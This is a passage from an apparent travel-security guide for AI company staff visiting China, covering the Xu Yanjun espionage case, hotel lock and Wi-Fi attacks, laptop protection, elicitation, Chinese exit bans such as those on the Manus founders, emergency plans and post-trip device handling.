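Belgium extradited Xu to the United States that October. His lawyer told the jury that the FBI had set Xu up, that aliases are common in China and that the case involved no trade secrets. The jury convicted Xu in November 2021 of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence. Xu served less than seven years in all, because President Biden granted him clemency on 22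 November 2024 in a swap for three Americans held in China, as Fox News' *Biden commutes nearly 1,500 sentences, pardons 39* reports.

### What the court established about hotel rooms

Xu worked with other MSS officers "to hack or copy computers in hotel rooms" while MSS hosts took the owners to dinner, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. The release is based on court documents and trial testimony, but the conviction does not prove that anyone entered a hotel room.

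In her opening statement, a prosecutor told the jury that a Honeywell engineer would testify that operatives copied his laptop in his hotel room while others entertained him, according to *Was alleged spy an unfortunate pawn in trade war*, from the Cincinnati television station WCPO. The station's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021) later covered the testimony of Gau, the engineer, including $5,000 in cash, a plane ticket and the proprietary slides, but not the laptop. This doesn't show that Gau failed to mention it, because a short news report can easily leave something out.

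The jury did not have to decide the point. For the conspiracy charges, jurors had to agree that Xu joined an agreement to steal secrets and that someone in it took at least one step to advance it, but they did not have to agree on which step. The indictment lists 26 steps under its first count, and none is an entry into a hotel room. However, prosecutors filed the indictment three days after the arrest, so they may not yet have read what was on Xu's phones.

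The room entries are therefore a claim by the US government, not a jury finding, though the government says trial evidence supports it. None of these accounts identifies the files taken or explains how anyone got into a room. A similar claim about Zheng is weaker. WCPO's *Chinese intelligence officer arrested in attempt to steal GE Aviation trade secrets* reports that Hull believed Xu had taken export-controlled data off Zheng's computer in China. The Sixth Circuit's account of the facts describes Zheng copying files to the computer, but not anyone taking them from it.

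Prosecutors described an attack on the laptop of Frederic Hascoet, a project manager at the French engine maker Safran. The Justice Department says that in 2013 Xu told a recruit inside Safran's Chinese facility to plant malware on the work computer of a French colleague who often visited. The aim was to get into Safran's network in France. Hascoet testified that his laptop picked up malware on a visit in January 2014 and that Safran's IT staff had to replace the hard drive, according to WCPO's *Prosecutors tie alleged spymaster Yangun Xu to malware attack*. The prosecutor said the malware came from a USB device. Locking his hotel room would not have helped Hascoet, because the person with the USB device also worked for Safran.

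Suspicions in this field tend to be repeated later as fact. For example, there was an earlier suspicion that someone had tampered with US commerce secretary Carlos Gutierrez's laptop in China. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) states that Chinese officials installed spyware on it, with no sign of doubt except the word "suspected" in the title.

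A travel policy can rest on weaker evidence than a criminal conviction. If the hosts already choose the hotel, pay for the room and arrange the dinner, sending someone to the room to get at a guest's devices takes very little extra effort. An AI company should plan for this on any trip where a state-linked host controls the guest's schedule.

### What an intruder can do during dinner

An intruder can copy a laptop's drive while its owner is at dinner. Copying one terabyte at 500 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes. How useful the copy is depends on the state in which the owner left the laptop.

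| State of the laptop | What one visit can yield | What still protects the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Off, with full-disk encryption | A scrambled copy of the drive, and a chance to plant something | The password, until the owner types it again |
| Locked or asleep | The same, and possibly the key from memory or a way in through a port | Protection of the memory and ports, which varies by model |
| Unlocked | Files, saved passwords and live sessions, and a chance to install software as the owner | Limits on what the account can reach |

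An intruder can copy an encrypted drive in one visit and may leave no trace on the laptop. If the intruder plants something to capture the password, such as a hidden camera or altered start-up software, it must either transmit the password or stay in place until the intruder returns, and the owner might find it in the meantime.

An intruder who has both a copy of the drive and the password can still open the copy after the owner changes the password, and can read files the owner has since deleted. But many recent laptops and phones tie the encryption key to a chip inside the device, so the intruder would also need the device itself. This is a good reason to choose such a model as a loaner.

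A cloud backup can expose a phone's contents even if the traveller protects the phone itself. WCPO's *FBI testifies to cryptic text messages, envelopes of cash* (2021) reports that someone remotely wiped a phone belonging to the colleague arrested with Xu, and that FBI examiners found "almost nothing" on it. But Xu had backed up his own iPhone to iCloud for years, and Hull told SpyCast that a search warrant for the account gave the FBI those backups, including diary entries about meetings with sources. IT staff should therefore turn off cloud backup on trip phones, because anyone who gets into the backup account can read a phone's contents without touching the phone.

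### Hotel locks, safes and Wi-Fi

Even attackers without state backing may be able to open a locked hotel room. In March 2024, the security researchers Lennert Wouters, Ian Carroll and colleagues disclosed Unsaflok, a set of flaws in dormakaba's Saflok keycard locks. Anyone with a keycard from an affected hotel, even an expired one, could forge a pair of cards that opened any room there. The flaws affected more than three million doors in about 13,000 properties across 131 countries.

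The researchers had told dormakaba in September 2022, but by the time they went public, hotels had upgraded or replaced only 36% of the affected locks. Repairs are slow because a hotel has to update or replace each lock, reissue its keycards, and upgrade the software and the machines that write them. The share is presumably higher now, but a guest can't tell by looking whether a particular door is safe. A free phone app can identify the type of keycard, and a Saflok card that still uses the old MIFARE Classic chip suggests that the hotel hasn't finished the upgrade.

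Forged cards could also open the deadbolt, so guests inside an affected room need the chain or latch as well. Locks record entries, but an entry with a forged card can appear under the wrong card or member of staff, so a log with no suspicious entries doesn't prove that no intruder came in.

Vision by VingCard, another widely used lock system, failed in the same way before Saflok did. In 2018 Tomi Tuominen and Timo Hirvonen of the Finnish security company F-Secure showed that they could make a master key for it from an ordinary guest card. They had started looking into hotel locks years earlier, after a colleague's laptop disappeared from a hotel room during a security conference, with no sign of forced entry. The manufacturer issued a software fix, which each hotel had to install.

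Fixing locks helps against thieves and private spies, but much less against the host state. An intelligence service in its own country can ask the hotel for a key, send someone in with the cleaner or choose the room in advance.

Room safes have a similar weakness. Most have a master code or override key so that staff can open them when guests forget their codes, and some hotels never change the manufacturer's master code. A safe will stop an opportunistic thief, so it is a reasonable place for a spare bank card. But a laptop gets little protection there and is easier for an intruder to find.

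Attackers have also used hotel networks to reach particular guests. In 2014 the Russian security company Kaspersky described a group it called Darkhotel, which had broken into the networks of luxury hotels, mostly in Asia. When a chosen guest joined the Wi-Fi by entering a surname and room number, the group offered a fake update for a program such as Adobe Flash. Guests who accepted it installed spyware. The targets included senior executives and research and development staff. The attackers removed their tools from the hotel network afterwards.

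In 2017 the US security company FireEye reported that APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, had attacked hotels in at least seven European countries and one in the Middle East. The group looked for the computers that ran the guest Wi-Fi. FireEye did not see it steal guests' passwords at those hotels. But in a separate case in 2016, the group logged in to a traveller's computer about 12 hours after the traveller used hotel Wi-Fi, probably with credentials taken from that network.

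These cases are old. Flash is gone, and most websites now encrypt their traffic, so passive eavesdropping yields less than it did. But fake updates still work, and a state can deliver them without breaking into a hotel. In July 2025 Microsoft reported that Secret Blizzard, a Russian state group, had targeted foreign embassies in Moscow through local internet providers. The group sent diplomats' devices to a login page like those on hotel Wi-Fi, then prompted the diplomats to install a supposed security program that made the devices trust websites controlled by the attackers.

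The work phone's roaming connection avoids both the hotel's network and its login page. If roaming fails and the traveller has to use the hotel Wi-Fi, they should refuse any prompt to install software after joining, and disconnect if the browser warns about a site's certificate. A traveller who has clicked through such a warning should tell the security team that evening.

### Protecting the laptop, in order of value

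The best protection is to keep the laptop at hand. An intruder in the hotel room can't copy a laptop that its owner has taken to dinner. People leave laptops behind because they are heavy or because carrying a bag to a banquet feels rude, so keeping them at hand takes some planning. It helps to bring a light loaner and to tell the hosts early that company rules require staff to keep their laptops with them. Two colleagues travelling together can take turns holding both laptops.

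Staff at official buildings and some companies ask visitors to leave phones and laptops in lockers at the entrance. The traveller should ask about this the day before and either come without devices or leave them with a colleague outside. Carrying a laptop also doesn't prevent theft, a search by officers or an attack over the network, and it doesn't help if the owner leaves the laptop on a lectern during the coffee break or lets a technician plug in a drive to load the slides.

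A traveller who has to leave a laptop in the room should shut it down completely a few minutes before going out, so that the encryption key has time to fade from memory. The traveller should still carry the security key and the paper backup codes, because an intruder who finds them with the laptop has most of what a login requires. Shutting down does not stop anyone from copying the drive or planting something in the laptop.

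Start-up integrity checks can detect whether an intruder has altered the software that runs before a laptop's operating system loads. Secure Boot checks that this software carries a valid signature from a trusted maker. Many business laptops also have a security chip that records a fingerprint of each piece of start-up software as it loads. IT staff can set the chip to release the disk encryption key only if the fingerprints match those recorded at the office. If an intruder has altered the start-up software, the laptop asks for a long recovery key instead of starting normally.

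The traveller shouldn't carry that recovery key, because the prompt for it is meant to warn of possible tampering. A firmware update can also trigger the prompt, which is another reason to install updates before the trip. These checks cover only software, so they won't detect a camera in the ceiling, a recording device between the keyboard and the main board, or an identical-looking laptop that an intruder has left in place of the real one to collect the password. To guard against cameras, the traveller can type the password with a jacket or towel over their hands.

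Seals are meant to show physical tampering. A tamper-evident bag is a plastic bag with a serial number and a closure that changes visibly when someone opens it. The traveller seals the laptop inside, photographs the closure and the number, and compares both on returning. The traveller can also paint glitter nail polish over the screws on the underside of the laptop and photograph it up close. The glitter settles at random, so an intruder who removes a screw can hardly recreate the pattern. Ryan Lackey and Eric Michaud recommended the nail polish method to travellers at a hacker conference in Hamburg in 2013.

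Skilled people can defeat most seals. Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested 94 kinds in the 1990s and found that one person with simple tools could quickly defeat all of them. An intelligence service that has a copy of the bag can also replace it without being noticed, unless the traveller checks the serial number. And a seal can only reveal tampering after it has happened.

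Suppose someone opens a laptop left in the room on 2% of trips, the seal reveals half of these intrusions, and it looks disturbed for innocent reasons on 5% of the other trips. Of 1,000 trips, 20 then involve an intrusion, and the seal reveals ten of them. Another 49 trips produce false alarms, so only about one alarm in six is real. An intact seal lowers the chance of an intrusion only from 2% to about 1%. These rates are invented, but a seal would have to be far better than this before a traveller could rely on it looking intact. A seal is still worth using, because the bag costs very little and, with a loaner laptop, a false alarm takes only a few hours' work to deal with.

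### Screens at the venue

The traveller will use the laptop in lecture halls, lounges and trains, where someone can read the screen without touching the device. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list observable screens as one of the ways insights can leak. If a method takes only a few lines of code, someone in the row behind can capture it in one photograph.

The most quoted evidence on this is a 2016 experiment by the Ponemon Institute, a US research firm. A tester posing as a temporary worker walked around the offices of 46 companies in eight countries, looked at desks and screens, took documents marked confidential and openly photographed a monitor. Management knew about the test but staff did not. The tester obtained sensitive information in 91% of 157 attempts, and in 68% of them nobody questioned or reported the tester.

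These results are weaker evidence about conferences than the headline figure suggests. The tester had a badge and was inside an office, where people trust whoever walks past, and an attempt counted as a success even if it yielded only one sensitive item. 3M, which sells privacy screens, sponsored the study. Only 52% of the sensitive information came from computer screens, so even a perfect screen filter would have left the rest exposed on desks, printers and whiteboards. The finding that people rarely challenge a stranger with a camera probably does apply to conferences, where most people are strangers and many take photographs.

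A privacy screen is a thin filter that makes the display look dark from more than about 30 degrees to either side. It is cheap and blocks the view from the next seat, but not from directly behind or from a camera on the balcony. Sitting against a wall removes the view from behind. Travellers should wait until they are home to open anything that would still be damaging if photographed. The filter doesn't affect what a projector shows, so speakers should turn off notifications and close everything except the slides before connecting the laptop.

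### Signs of tampering

A careful intruder may leave no sign at all. Those that travellers can notice include:

- a torn or stretched seal, a different serial number, or a glitter pattern that doesn't match the photograph
- a laptop that is warm, running or asleep after the owner shut it down
- a request for the recovery key, or a start-up screen the traveller hasn't seen before
- a correct password that fails and then works on the second try
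- fresh scratches around the screws, or an adapter or cable that the traveller didn't bring
- an alert about a login or a new device on the temporary account

Each of these has innocent explanations, since cleaners move bags and people mistype passwords. The traveller should still respond the same way every time and not try to work out the cause alone.

A traveller who suspects that someone has tampered with a laptop left in a room should not type the password, because the intruder may have planted something to capture it. If the laptop is off, it should stay off. If it is on, the traveller should disconnect it from any network and ask the security team whether to shut it down, since examiners may want what is in its memory. The traveller should call from outside the room, in case there is a microphone in it, and use a phone that was not there during the suspected tampering.

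A traveller who finds signs of possible tampering with their laptop photographs them, notes when they left the laptop and when they returned, puts it in a fresh bag and carries it home unused for examination. The security team cancels the temporary account's sessions, and also blocks the account if the traveller has used the laptop since the suspected intrusion. If the traveller has already typed the disk password, the team should assume that an intruder knows it and may have read everything on the drive.

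Confronting hotel staff or going to the local police before speaking to the company is usually a mistake. If a thief was responsible, the company can still report the incident the next day, but if the state was, an accusation would reveal what the traveller noticed and may lead to questioning. The organisers already have the slides, so the engineer in Shanghai can give Wednesday's talk from the venue's computer while the laptop stays in its bag.

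## Approaches, questioning and exit bans

Device rules can't stop someone from drawing an engineer into a revealing conversation, offering money, threatening a relative or keeping the engineer from going home. Suspending the engineer's access before the trip limits what anyone can gain by doing so. Travellers can also prepare by learning a few replies and deciding in advance when to walk away.

| Pressure | Warning signs | Suitable reply | When to stop |
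|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected host or official | A stranger joins a planned meeting, or questions move from the talk to colleagues and unpublished work | "I can only discuss what we've published." | When the person asks again after a refusal, or suggests going somewhere private |
| Paid follow-up offer | A high fee for easy work, cash, or a request not to tell the employer | "My company has to approve paid work. Please email them." | At once if the offer involves cash or secrecy |
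| Questioning at the border or hotel | Officers ask about training methods or colleagues instead of the visit | "I'm not authorised to discuss that. May I call my consulate?" | As soon as officers confirm that the traveller is free to go |
| Pressure through relatives | A stranger knows family details, or officials have visited the traveller's parents | "I can't decide that. I have to tell my company." | At the first mention of a favour or a threat |
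| Ban on leaving | Officers hold the passport or turn the traveller back at the airport | "Which authority decided this, and may I have it in writing?" | Stop trying to leave, and call the lawyer |

### Strangers and paid offers

When a stranger at a conference changes the subject, for example from an engineer's talk to which colleagues are unhappy at work, that is a better warning sign than good questions or the presence of officials. Most strangers who ask good questions are just interested, and officials often attend Chinese technology events.

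Elicitation means drawing out information through ordinary conversation. An FBI brochure on elicitation describes techniques that could work well on researchers. The questioner may say something wrong and wait for the expert to correct it, or give a high and a low figure and hope the expert narrows the range. Someone who remarks that a new model must have needed between 10,000 and 100,000 chips may be using the second technique.

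Researchers can give a method away by denying wrong guesses and refusing to comment on right ones. If a questioner has narrowed the method down to eight possibilities, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, because each one can halve the list, and a sudden silence works as well as a yes. The researcher therefore has to refuse to discuss the topic at all before the guessing starts. The FBI suggests referring the person to public sources, asking why they want to know, or saying that the security office would have to approve the discussion.

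Paid work often begins with something harmless, like the talks that Xu Yanjun paid aviation engineers to give. Travellers can test an institute by asking it to email their employer, which a genuine one will usually be willing to do. Travellers who have already taken money should tell the company that day. The company should treat them leniently if they do, since the payer could use a fear of dismissal to threaten them.

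If someone approaches the traveller again after a clear refusal, or mentions an internal project by name, the traveller should call the security team and plan to leave early. The company should pay for the new ticket without argument.

### Questioning by officers

Chinese immigration officers can question travellers about the purpose of their trip. Article 3 of China's new exit and entry rules also lets them require documents and electronic data to verify it, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Travellers must cooperate, and officers can stop anyone who makes a false statement from entering or leaving. Article 3 doesn't mention passwords.

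It also makes the writer of an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy, so officers may compare the host's account with the traveller's. A short company letter giving the dates, host and purpose of the trip helps the traveller answer consistently, provided the letter matches the visa application.

Travellers should truthfully answer questions about their job, hotel and itinerary. Questions about how a model was trained go well beyond what is needed to check a visit, and travellers should politely decline to answer them rather than invent an answer. They should not sign any statement they can't read.

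Officers may also come to the hotel or invite the traveller to "tea", a common Chinese euphemism for informal questioning. The traveller should ask to see identification and ask whether attendance is compulsory. The traveller can decline a voluntary meeting and call the lawyer, but should message the security line before going to a compulsory one. If officers ask for a second meeting, the lawyer should advise whether the traveller may fly home first, because ignoring a formal summons could make matters worse.

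A Chinese researcher arriving in Seattle needs similar preparation. Foreign visitors generally have no right to a lawyer during a US border inspection. They can ask to withdraw their request for entry and fly home, but officers don't have to agree.

### Pressure through relatives

Pressure through family may begin with a phone call from a parent, who mentions that polite officials came by and asked about the traveller's job. The officials may not have threatened anyone. The traveller should avoid discussing work on that call, write down what the parent remembers, and tell the company through the approved messaging app.

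Once the company suspends the traveller's access, officials have less reason to keep pressing for a login. But the pressure may continue after the traveller returns home, especially if the traveller knows a valuable method. If it does, the company should ask what the family wants before acting, since a complaint to the authorities could make life harder for the traveller's parents.

Leaving early protects the traveller in this situation, but the relatives stay behind, so it isn't always right. If officials have asked only general questions, the traveller can usually finish the visit with extra check-ins. If they have made a specific demand, the traveller should talk to the lawyer and aim to leave before the deadline.

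### The Manus founders

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore in July 2025. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency called two founders, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Financial Times cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

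The founders could still travel within China, as eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* (2026) notes. The day after the Financial Times published its report, a foreign ministry spokesperson said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026).

On 27 April the Chinese government prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. From the beginning of June, Meta blocked Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). That was about ten weeks after the exit bans became public, though Meta may have cut off the two founders earlier. By August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent'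 operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

China has since lifted both exit bans, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for a product launch, so his ban lasted less than seven months. Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that the company was stable in early December, with Xiao as chief executive and more than 100 staff in Singapore.

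A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that regulators had achieved their aim of blocking it and that Chinese investors now dominated the company's ownership. The order of events is consistent with officials using the bans as leverage, but also with officials keeping the founders in China for an investigation and letting them go when it ended.

The founders lived in Singapore and became subject to an exit ban only because they went to the meeting. An employee who receives a similar summons should speak to a lawyer before booking a flight, and offer written answers, a video call or a meeting in a third country instead. Refusing to attend may still harm the company's business in China, so the company and the employee should decide together whether to go.

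### The rules since September 2026

Chinese authorities barred the Manus founders from leaving the country six months before new exit and entry rules took effect. The rules, State Council Order No. 841, set out when officials can impose exit bans and how they should notify the people affected.

Under Article 4, the commerce ministry and other central government departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. This ban has no fixed time limit, as *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026), an analysis from the law firm DLA Piper, points out. The other bans in the article last from six months to three years.

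Article 6 normally requires the authority to give the person written notice of the facts, reasons and legal basis for an exit ban, and of the ways to challenge it. The authority can withhold this notice if telling the person could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A suspected leak of AI technology could easily fall under that exception, so an engineer might discover the ban only at passport control.

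Under Article 5, officials can ban foreigners from entering China for one to five years for making false statements or if China has punished them for certain border offences. They can also turn away people on sanctions lists such as the Unreliable Entity List. Someone banned from entering may lose a job or miss a family visit, but an entry ban doesn't trap them in China.

Under China's 2013 exit and entry law, officials can stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects or defendants in a criminal case, or if another law or regulation bars them from leaving. CISTEC, the Japanese export control body, notes that this could apply to foreigners who break export control rules. A court can also stop a foreigner from leaving over an unresolved civil case, so executives should check for disputes with Chinese partners before they travel.

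The Chinese government says the new rules target illegal activity and make enforcement more consistent. AP's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, gave ordinary travellers the same assurance as the immigration agency. An unnamed police university professor told the Global Times that the technology ban applies only when there is both a violation and a possible danger to security, so it doesn't cover normal business trips or academic exchanges. The newspaper adds that the US can refuse passports to people whose activities abroad seriously damage national security, and that Australia has similar powers.

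The professor is right about the two conditions, and written notice is a safeguard when officials give it. But government departments make the decision, and the phrase "may endanger" gives them broad discretion. The comparison with passport refusals is only partly fair, because someone who is refused a passport finds out before the trip, while a visitor to China may not learn of an exit ban until they try to leave.

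The 2013 law already lets central government departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests, as Song and Guan (2026) explain in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. This power is broader than Article 4 and doesn't require a technology violation, so someone who meets neither of Article 4's conditions could still be stopped from leaving.

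### Chinese citizens and dual nationals

Song and Guan write that officials may not impose an exit ban solely because of someone's occupation or employer. A Chinese citizen therefore doesn't break these rules just by working for an American AI developer. But Song and Guan list AI research staff among those who need particular attention, along with employees who join overseas competitors. They also advise companies to ask whether conversations, remote access or cloud storage could count as transferring controlled technology abroad.

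Past employment therefore matters a lot. Suppose one engineer left a Chinese AI company last year for a competitor in California, while a colleague has worked only in the United States since university. If officials suspect the first engineer took controlled technology to the new job, they could use a family visit to impose an exit ban with no end date. The colleague has no former Chinese employer to make that accusation. But both could face a ban for unlawful activities abroad that endanger China's "national security and interests", a phrase Article 4 doesn't define.

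Before an engineer's first visit home after such a move, the new employer should pay for a Chinese lawyer to review the risk. It helps if the employer has a record showing that the engineer brought no files from the old job and that it told the engineer not to use the old company's methods. The engineer should take legal advice before deciding whether to share this record with Chinese officials.

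Chinese citizens with US green cards can't expect the US consulate to intervene in an exit ban. They may also lose their US residence if the ban keeps them abroad for more than a year without a re-entry permit, so an immigration lawyer should start work as soon as the ban becomes known.

Dual nationals are in a less straightforward position because China doesn't recognise dual nationality. A Chinese citizen who has settled abroad and voluntarily acquires another nationality automatically loses Chinese nationality. Song and Guan stress that keeping an old passport or household registration doesn't change this. Officials can compare travel and registration databases more easily than before, and using outdated Chinese documents can lead to penalties or trouble leaving.

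US citizens who enter China on Chinese documents, or whom China regards as Chinese from birth, may get no visits from US consular staff if officials detain them. A naturalised American should therefore enter on a US passport with the right visa and sort out any old Chinese registration before travelling. The employer should ask travellers privately which passports they hold, and use the answer only to arrange help.

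### Other exit bans and detentions

The risk extends to foreign citizens and to people outside the technology industry. In July 2025 China's foreign ministry said that Chenyue Mao, a US-based banker at Wells Fargo, was involved in a criminal case and couldn't leave during the investigation. The bank suspended staff travel to China.

The State Department disclosed the same month that a US patent office employee was under an exit ban. The Washington Post reported that the employee had not declared a US government job on the visa application. If so, the employee's trouble may have begun with that application, before the trip.

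Detention is more severe for the traveller than an exit ban. China detained at least 17 Japanese citizens under its espionage law between 2014 and mid-2024, and five were still in custody at the end of that period, according to a Nikkei report summarised in Chinascope's *China Intensifies Anti-Espionage Measures with New Regulations and Nationwide Efforts*. One was an executive of the drug company Astellas. Officials detained him in March 2023 and formally arrested him that October, and a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage in July 2025.

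With seventeen known detentions in about ten years, a Japanese employee was very unlikely to be detained on any one business trip. The Astellas case still matters for planning because it took more than two years to reach a verdict. The Manus case more closely resembles the situation of a Western AI developer's staff because Meta had bought the company, but that dispute was about the sale, not the founders' research for Meta.

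### An emergency plan

The company and the traveller should agree on an emergency plan before departure. The engineer in Shanghai could send a short message to the security line at 8 a.m. and 10 p.m. local time, which in summer are 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. in California. A missed check-in starts the sequence below.

| Time after a missed check-in | Action | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Message and call the traveller, then any colleague on the trip and the hotel | Duty security officer |
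| 1 hour | End the temporary account's sessions and close the trip folder | Duty security officer, without further approval |
| 3 hours | Call the local lawyer and the traveller's chosen family contact | Travel security manager |
| 6 hours | Contact the traveller's consulate | Company lawyer |
| 24 hours | Decide on a search, further legal help and the next steps for the family | Senior executive |

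The early steps should happen even though most missed check-ins will have innocent causes. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff make 200 five-day trips a year, are due to check in twice a day, and forget 2% of check-ins. That produces 40 false alarms a year. If a phone call resolves nine in ten within an hour, the company cuts access unnecessarily four times a year. Each time, the traveller loses a temporary mailbox for a while, but their normal account is already suspended. The disruption is small enough that the duty officer shouldn't need a manager's permission.

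Cutting off the traveller's account access during an interview could make officers suspicious. The traveller can truthfully explain that the company closes accounts automatically after a missed check-in, as long as it does so for everyone.

A duress phrase lets a traveller ask for help while someone is listening. It should sound ordinary but be unlikely to come up by chance, like a request to water a nonexistent office plant. Each traveller memorises a different phrase and keeps it off every device. A colleague who hears it continues the conversation normally, then has the duty officer cut the traveller's access and call the lawyer. The phrase must never restore access, so an impostor who learns it can cause only an inconvenience.

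Before the trip, the company should hire a lawyer in the destination who handles criminal cases and exit bans. Signing the engagement papers in advance and giving the traveller's family a copy also helps, because in China close relatives can appoint a lawyer for someone in detention. In national security cases, lawyers need the investigators' permission to visit, and police can hold a suspect at a designated location for up to six months. Even a good lawyer may therefore have no contact with the traveller for a long time.

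Under a US–China consular agreement, Chinese authorities must notify the US consulate within four days of detaining an American. An exit ban isn't a detention, so the traveller or the company should contact the consulate directly. Consular staff can provide a list of lawyers, contact the family and visit a detained citizen, but they can't overturn a ban.

A traveller under an exit ban should not try another airport or a land border. An illegal crossing could turn an administrative problem into a criminal one and lead to a further ban. The lawyer should find out which authority imposed the ban and how to challenge it. If the traveller is a foreign national, the lawyer should also apply to extend their visa before it expires. The company should expect to pay for months of accommodation and legal fees. The $15,000 that OpenAI offers staff for trouble at the US border would cover little of this.

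The family needs one named person at the company who calls every day, even when there is no news. The company should keep paying the traveller's salary and hire an immigration lawyer for a spouse or children whose visas depend on the traveller's job. Relatives in China may need their own lawyer, since their interests can differ from the company's. The company should get agreement from the family and the traveller's lawyer before speaking to the press. Publicity may encourage a government to help, but can also make it harder for officials to let the traveller leave quietly.

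## Handling devices and accounts after the trip

Most trips end with an ordinary flight home. The traveller arrives with a laptop and one or two phones that someone may have tampered with, and a temporary account that someone else may be able to use. The company needs to stop an attacker from using either to reach its main systems, and these steps work best in order:

1. Once home, the traveller switches the devices off and connects them to nothing, including the home Wi-Fi.
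2. On the next working day, the traveller hands them in and tells the security team whether they were ever out of sight.
3. An administrator shuts down the temporary account.
4. The traveller changes every password entered on the devices, using a different computer.
5. The security team decides whether to wipe, examine or destroy each device.
6. A member of the security team holds a short debrief.
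7. An administrator restores normal access.

If the traveller lands on a Saturday, the administrator should shut down the account and the traveller should change the passwords that day, without waiting for the office to open.

### The White House delegation's return from China

The White House used a similar procedure in November 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. After Air Force One took off, a crew member collected the spare phones that White House staff had used in China so that officials could erase or destroy them. The Jerusalem Post's *Air Force One journalists required to surrender phones over espionage fears* attributes this account to Jennifer Jacobs, a CBS correspondent who was aboard. Journalists had to keep any phone they had used in China in a signal-blocking bag until the plane landed in the United States. Many had left their usual phones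 and laptops in such bags on the aircraft throughout the visit, and could use them on the flight home.

*Vilde tiltag* (Pedersen, 2026), a Danish account of Fox News' coverage, gives fear of spying as the reason. Trump told a reporter that the White House wanted to be careful. None of these accounts mentions spyware on any of the phones, so the case is evidence of how officials judge the risk, but not of an attack.

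Staff either gave up their trip phones permanently or got them back wiped, while journalists got theirs back unchanged. The bags protected the aircraft during the flight, but they did not protect a newsroom if a journalist opened its email on the same phone the next day. An AI company should treat its travellers' devices the way the White House treated its staff's.

The order also caused confusion. Katz (2026) wrote that day, in *Reporters' Phones Confiscated Aboard Air Force One After Trump Leaves China*, that it was unclear who had ordered the measure or when reporters would get their phones back. Some people speculated that the plane was about to change its route. A company can avoid such confusion by telling travellers before they leave which devices it will collect.

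After a summit in Beijing six months earlier, US officials had collected items before anyone boarded the plane. AFP's *Showdowns and spycraft on Trump Xi summit sidelines* (2026) reports that staff and journalists had to hand over all the badges and pins they had received from the Chinese side. Emily Goodin, a journalist on the trip, wrote that officials threw these and the staff's burner phones into a bin at the foot of the aircraft stairs, and added, "Nothing from China allowed on the plane." Free Press Journal's *'Gifts Dumped In Trash Bin'* reproduces her post. National Security Journal explains that the Americans had brought the phones with them, although some accounts implied that China had supplied them.

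Throwing a phone away before boarding keeps a possible listening device off the aircraft. But whoever empties the bin may be able to read the phone's data, and the owner can no longer examine the phone. It is not publicly known whether US officials took the contents of the bin with them. The November method, which kept the phones in American possession, suits a company better. Staff should bring their trip devices home but leave behind conference badges, which often contain a radio chip, and electronic gifts such as power banks.

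### What a signal-blocking bag does

A Faraday bag has a conductive lining that blocks radio waves. While the bag is properly closed, a phone inside can't use the mobile network, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite positioning. So spyware on the phone can't send data or receive instructions, and nobody can attack the phone by radio.

A Faraday bag doesn't remove spyware or recover data that has already left the phone. Sound still gets in, so the phone can keep recording through its microphone and send the recording once it is out of the bag. The bag also blocks the company's remote wipe command. A worn lining or a badly folded flap can let signals through. Calling the phone while it is in the bag is a useful check, but it tests only the mobile connection.

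For a routine return, switching the phone off is usually enough. A Faraday bag adds some protection because spyware can make a phone look switched off when it isn't. The bag is most useful when the traveller suspects tampering and the phone is still on, because it keeps the phone disconnected while it stays on until someone can examine its memory. The phone needs a battery pack in the bag, since searching for a signal drains the battery quickly.

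### Closing the account and changing credentials

Verto's *Post-Travel Mobile Device Actions*, a procedure for staff who travel outside Australia, requires a factory reset before a phone rejoins the company network. It lists resetting the phone first and retiring exposed credentials second, but the credentials are more urgent because a reset doesn't necessarily end the phone's sessions on the server.

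The administrator should block the temporary account and end its sessions, but not delete it yet, because its login records may be the best evidence of an attack. A login from a city the traveller never visited, for instance, is easier to interpret than most of what an examiner finds on a laptop. The administrator should also check for forwarding rules, newly registered security keys and apps with permission to read the mailbox, all of which an attacker could have added. Colleagues who exchanged messages with the traveller should block the trip phone's messaging account so that nobody can use it to impersonate the traveller.

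The traveller then changes every password, PIN and code entered on the devices, including those for airline and hotel accounts. Any password or passcode used at home that resembles the laptop's disk password or the phone's passcode has to change too. A hardware security key that never left the traveller's possession can be used again. If someone else has held it, the company should retire it, because that person could have logged in with it or swapped it for a lookalike.

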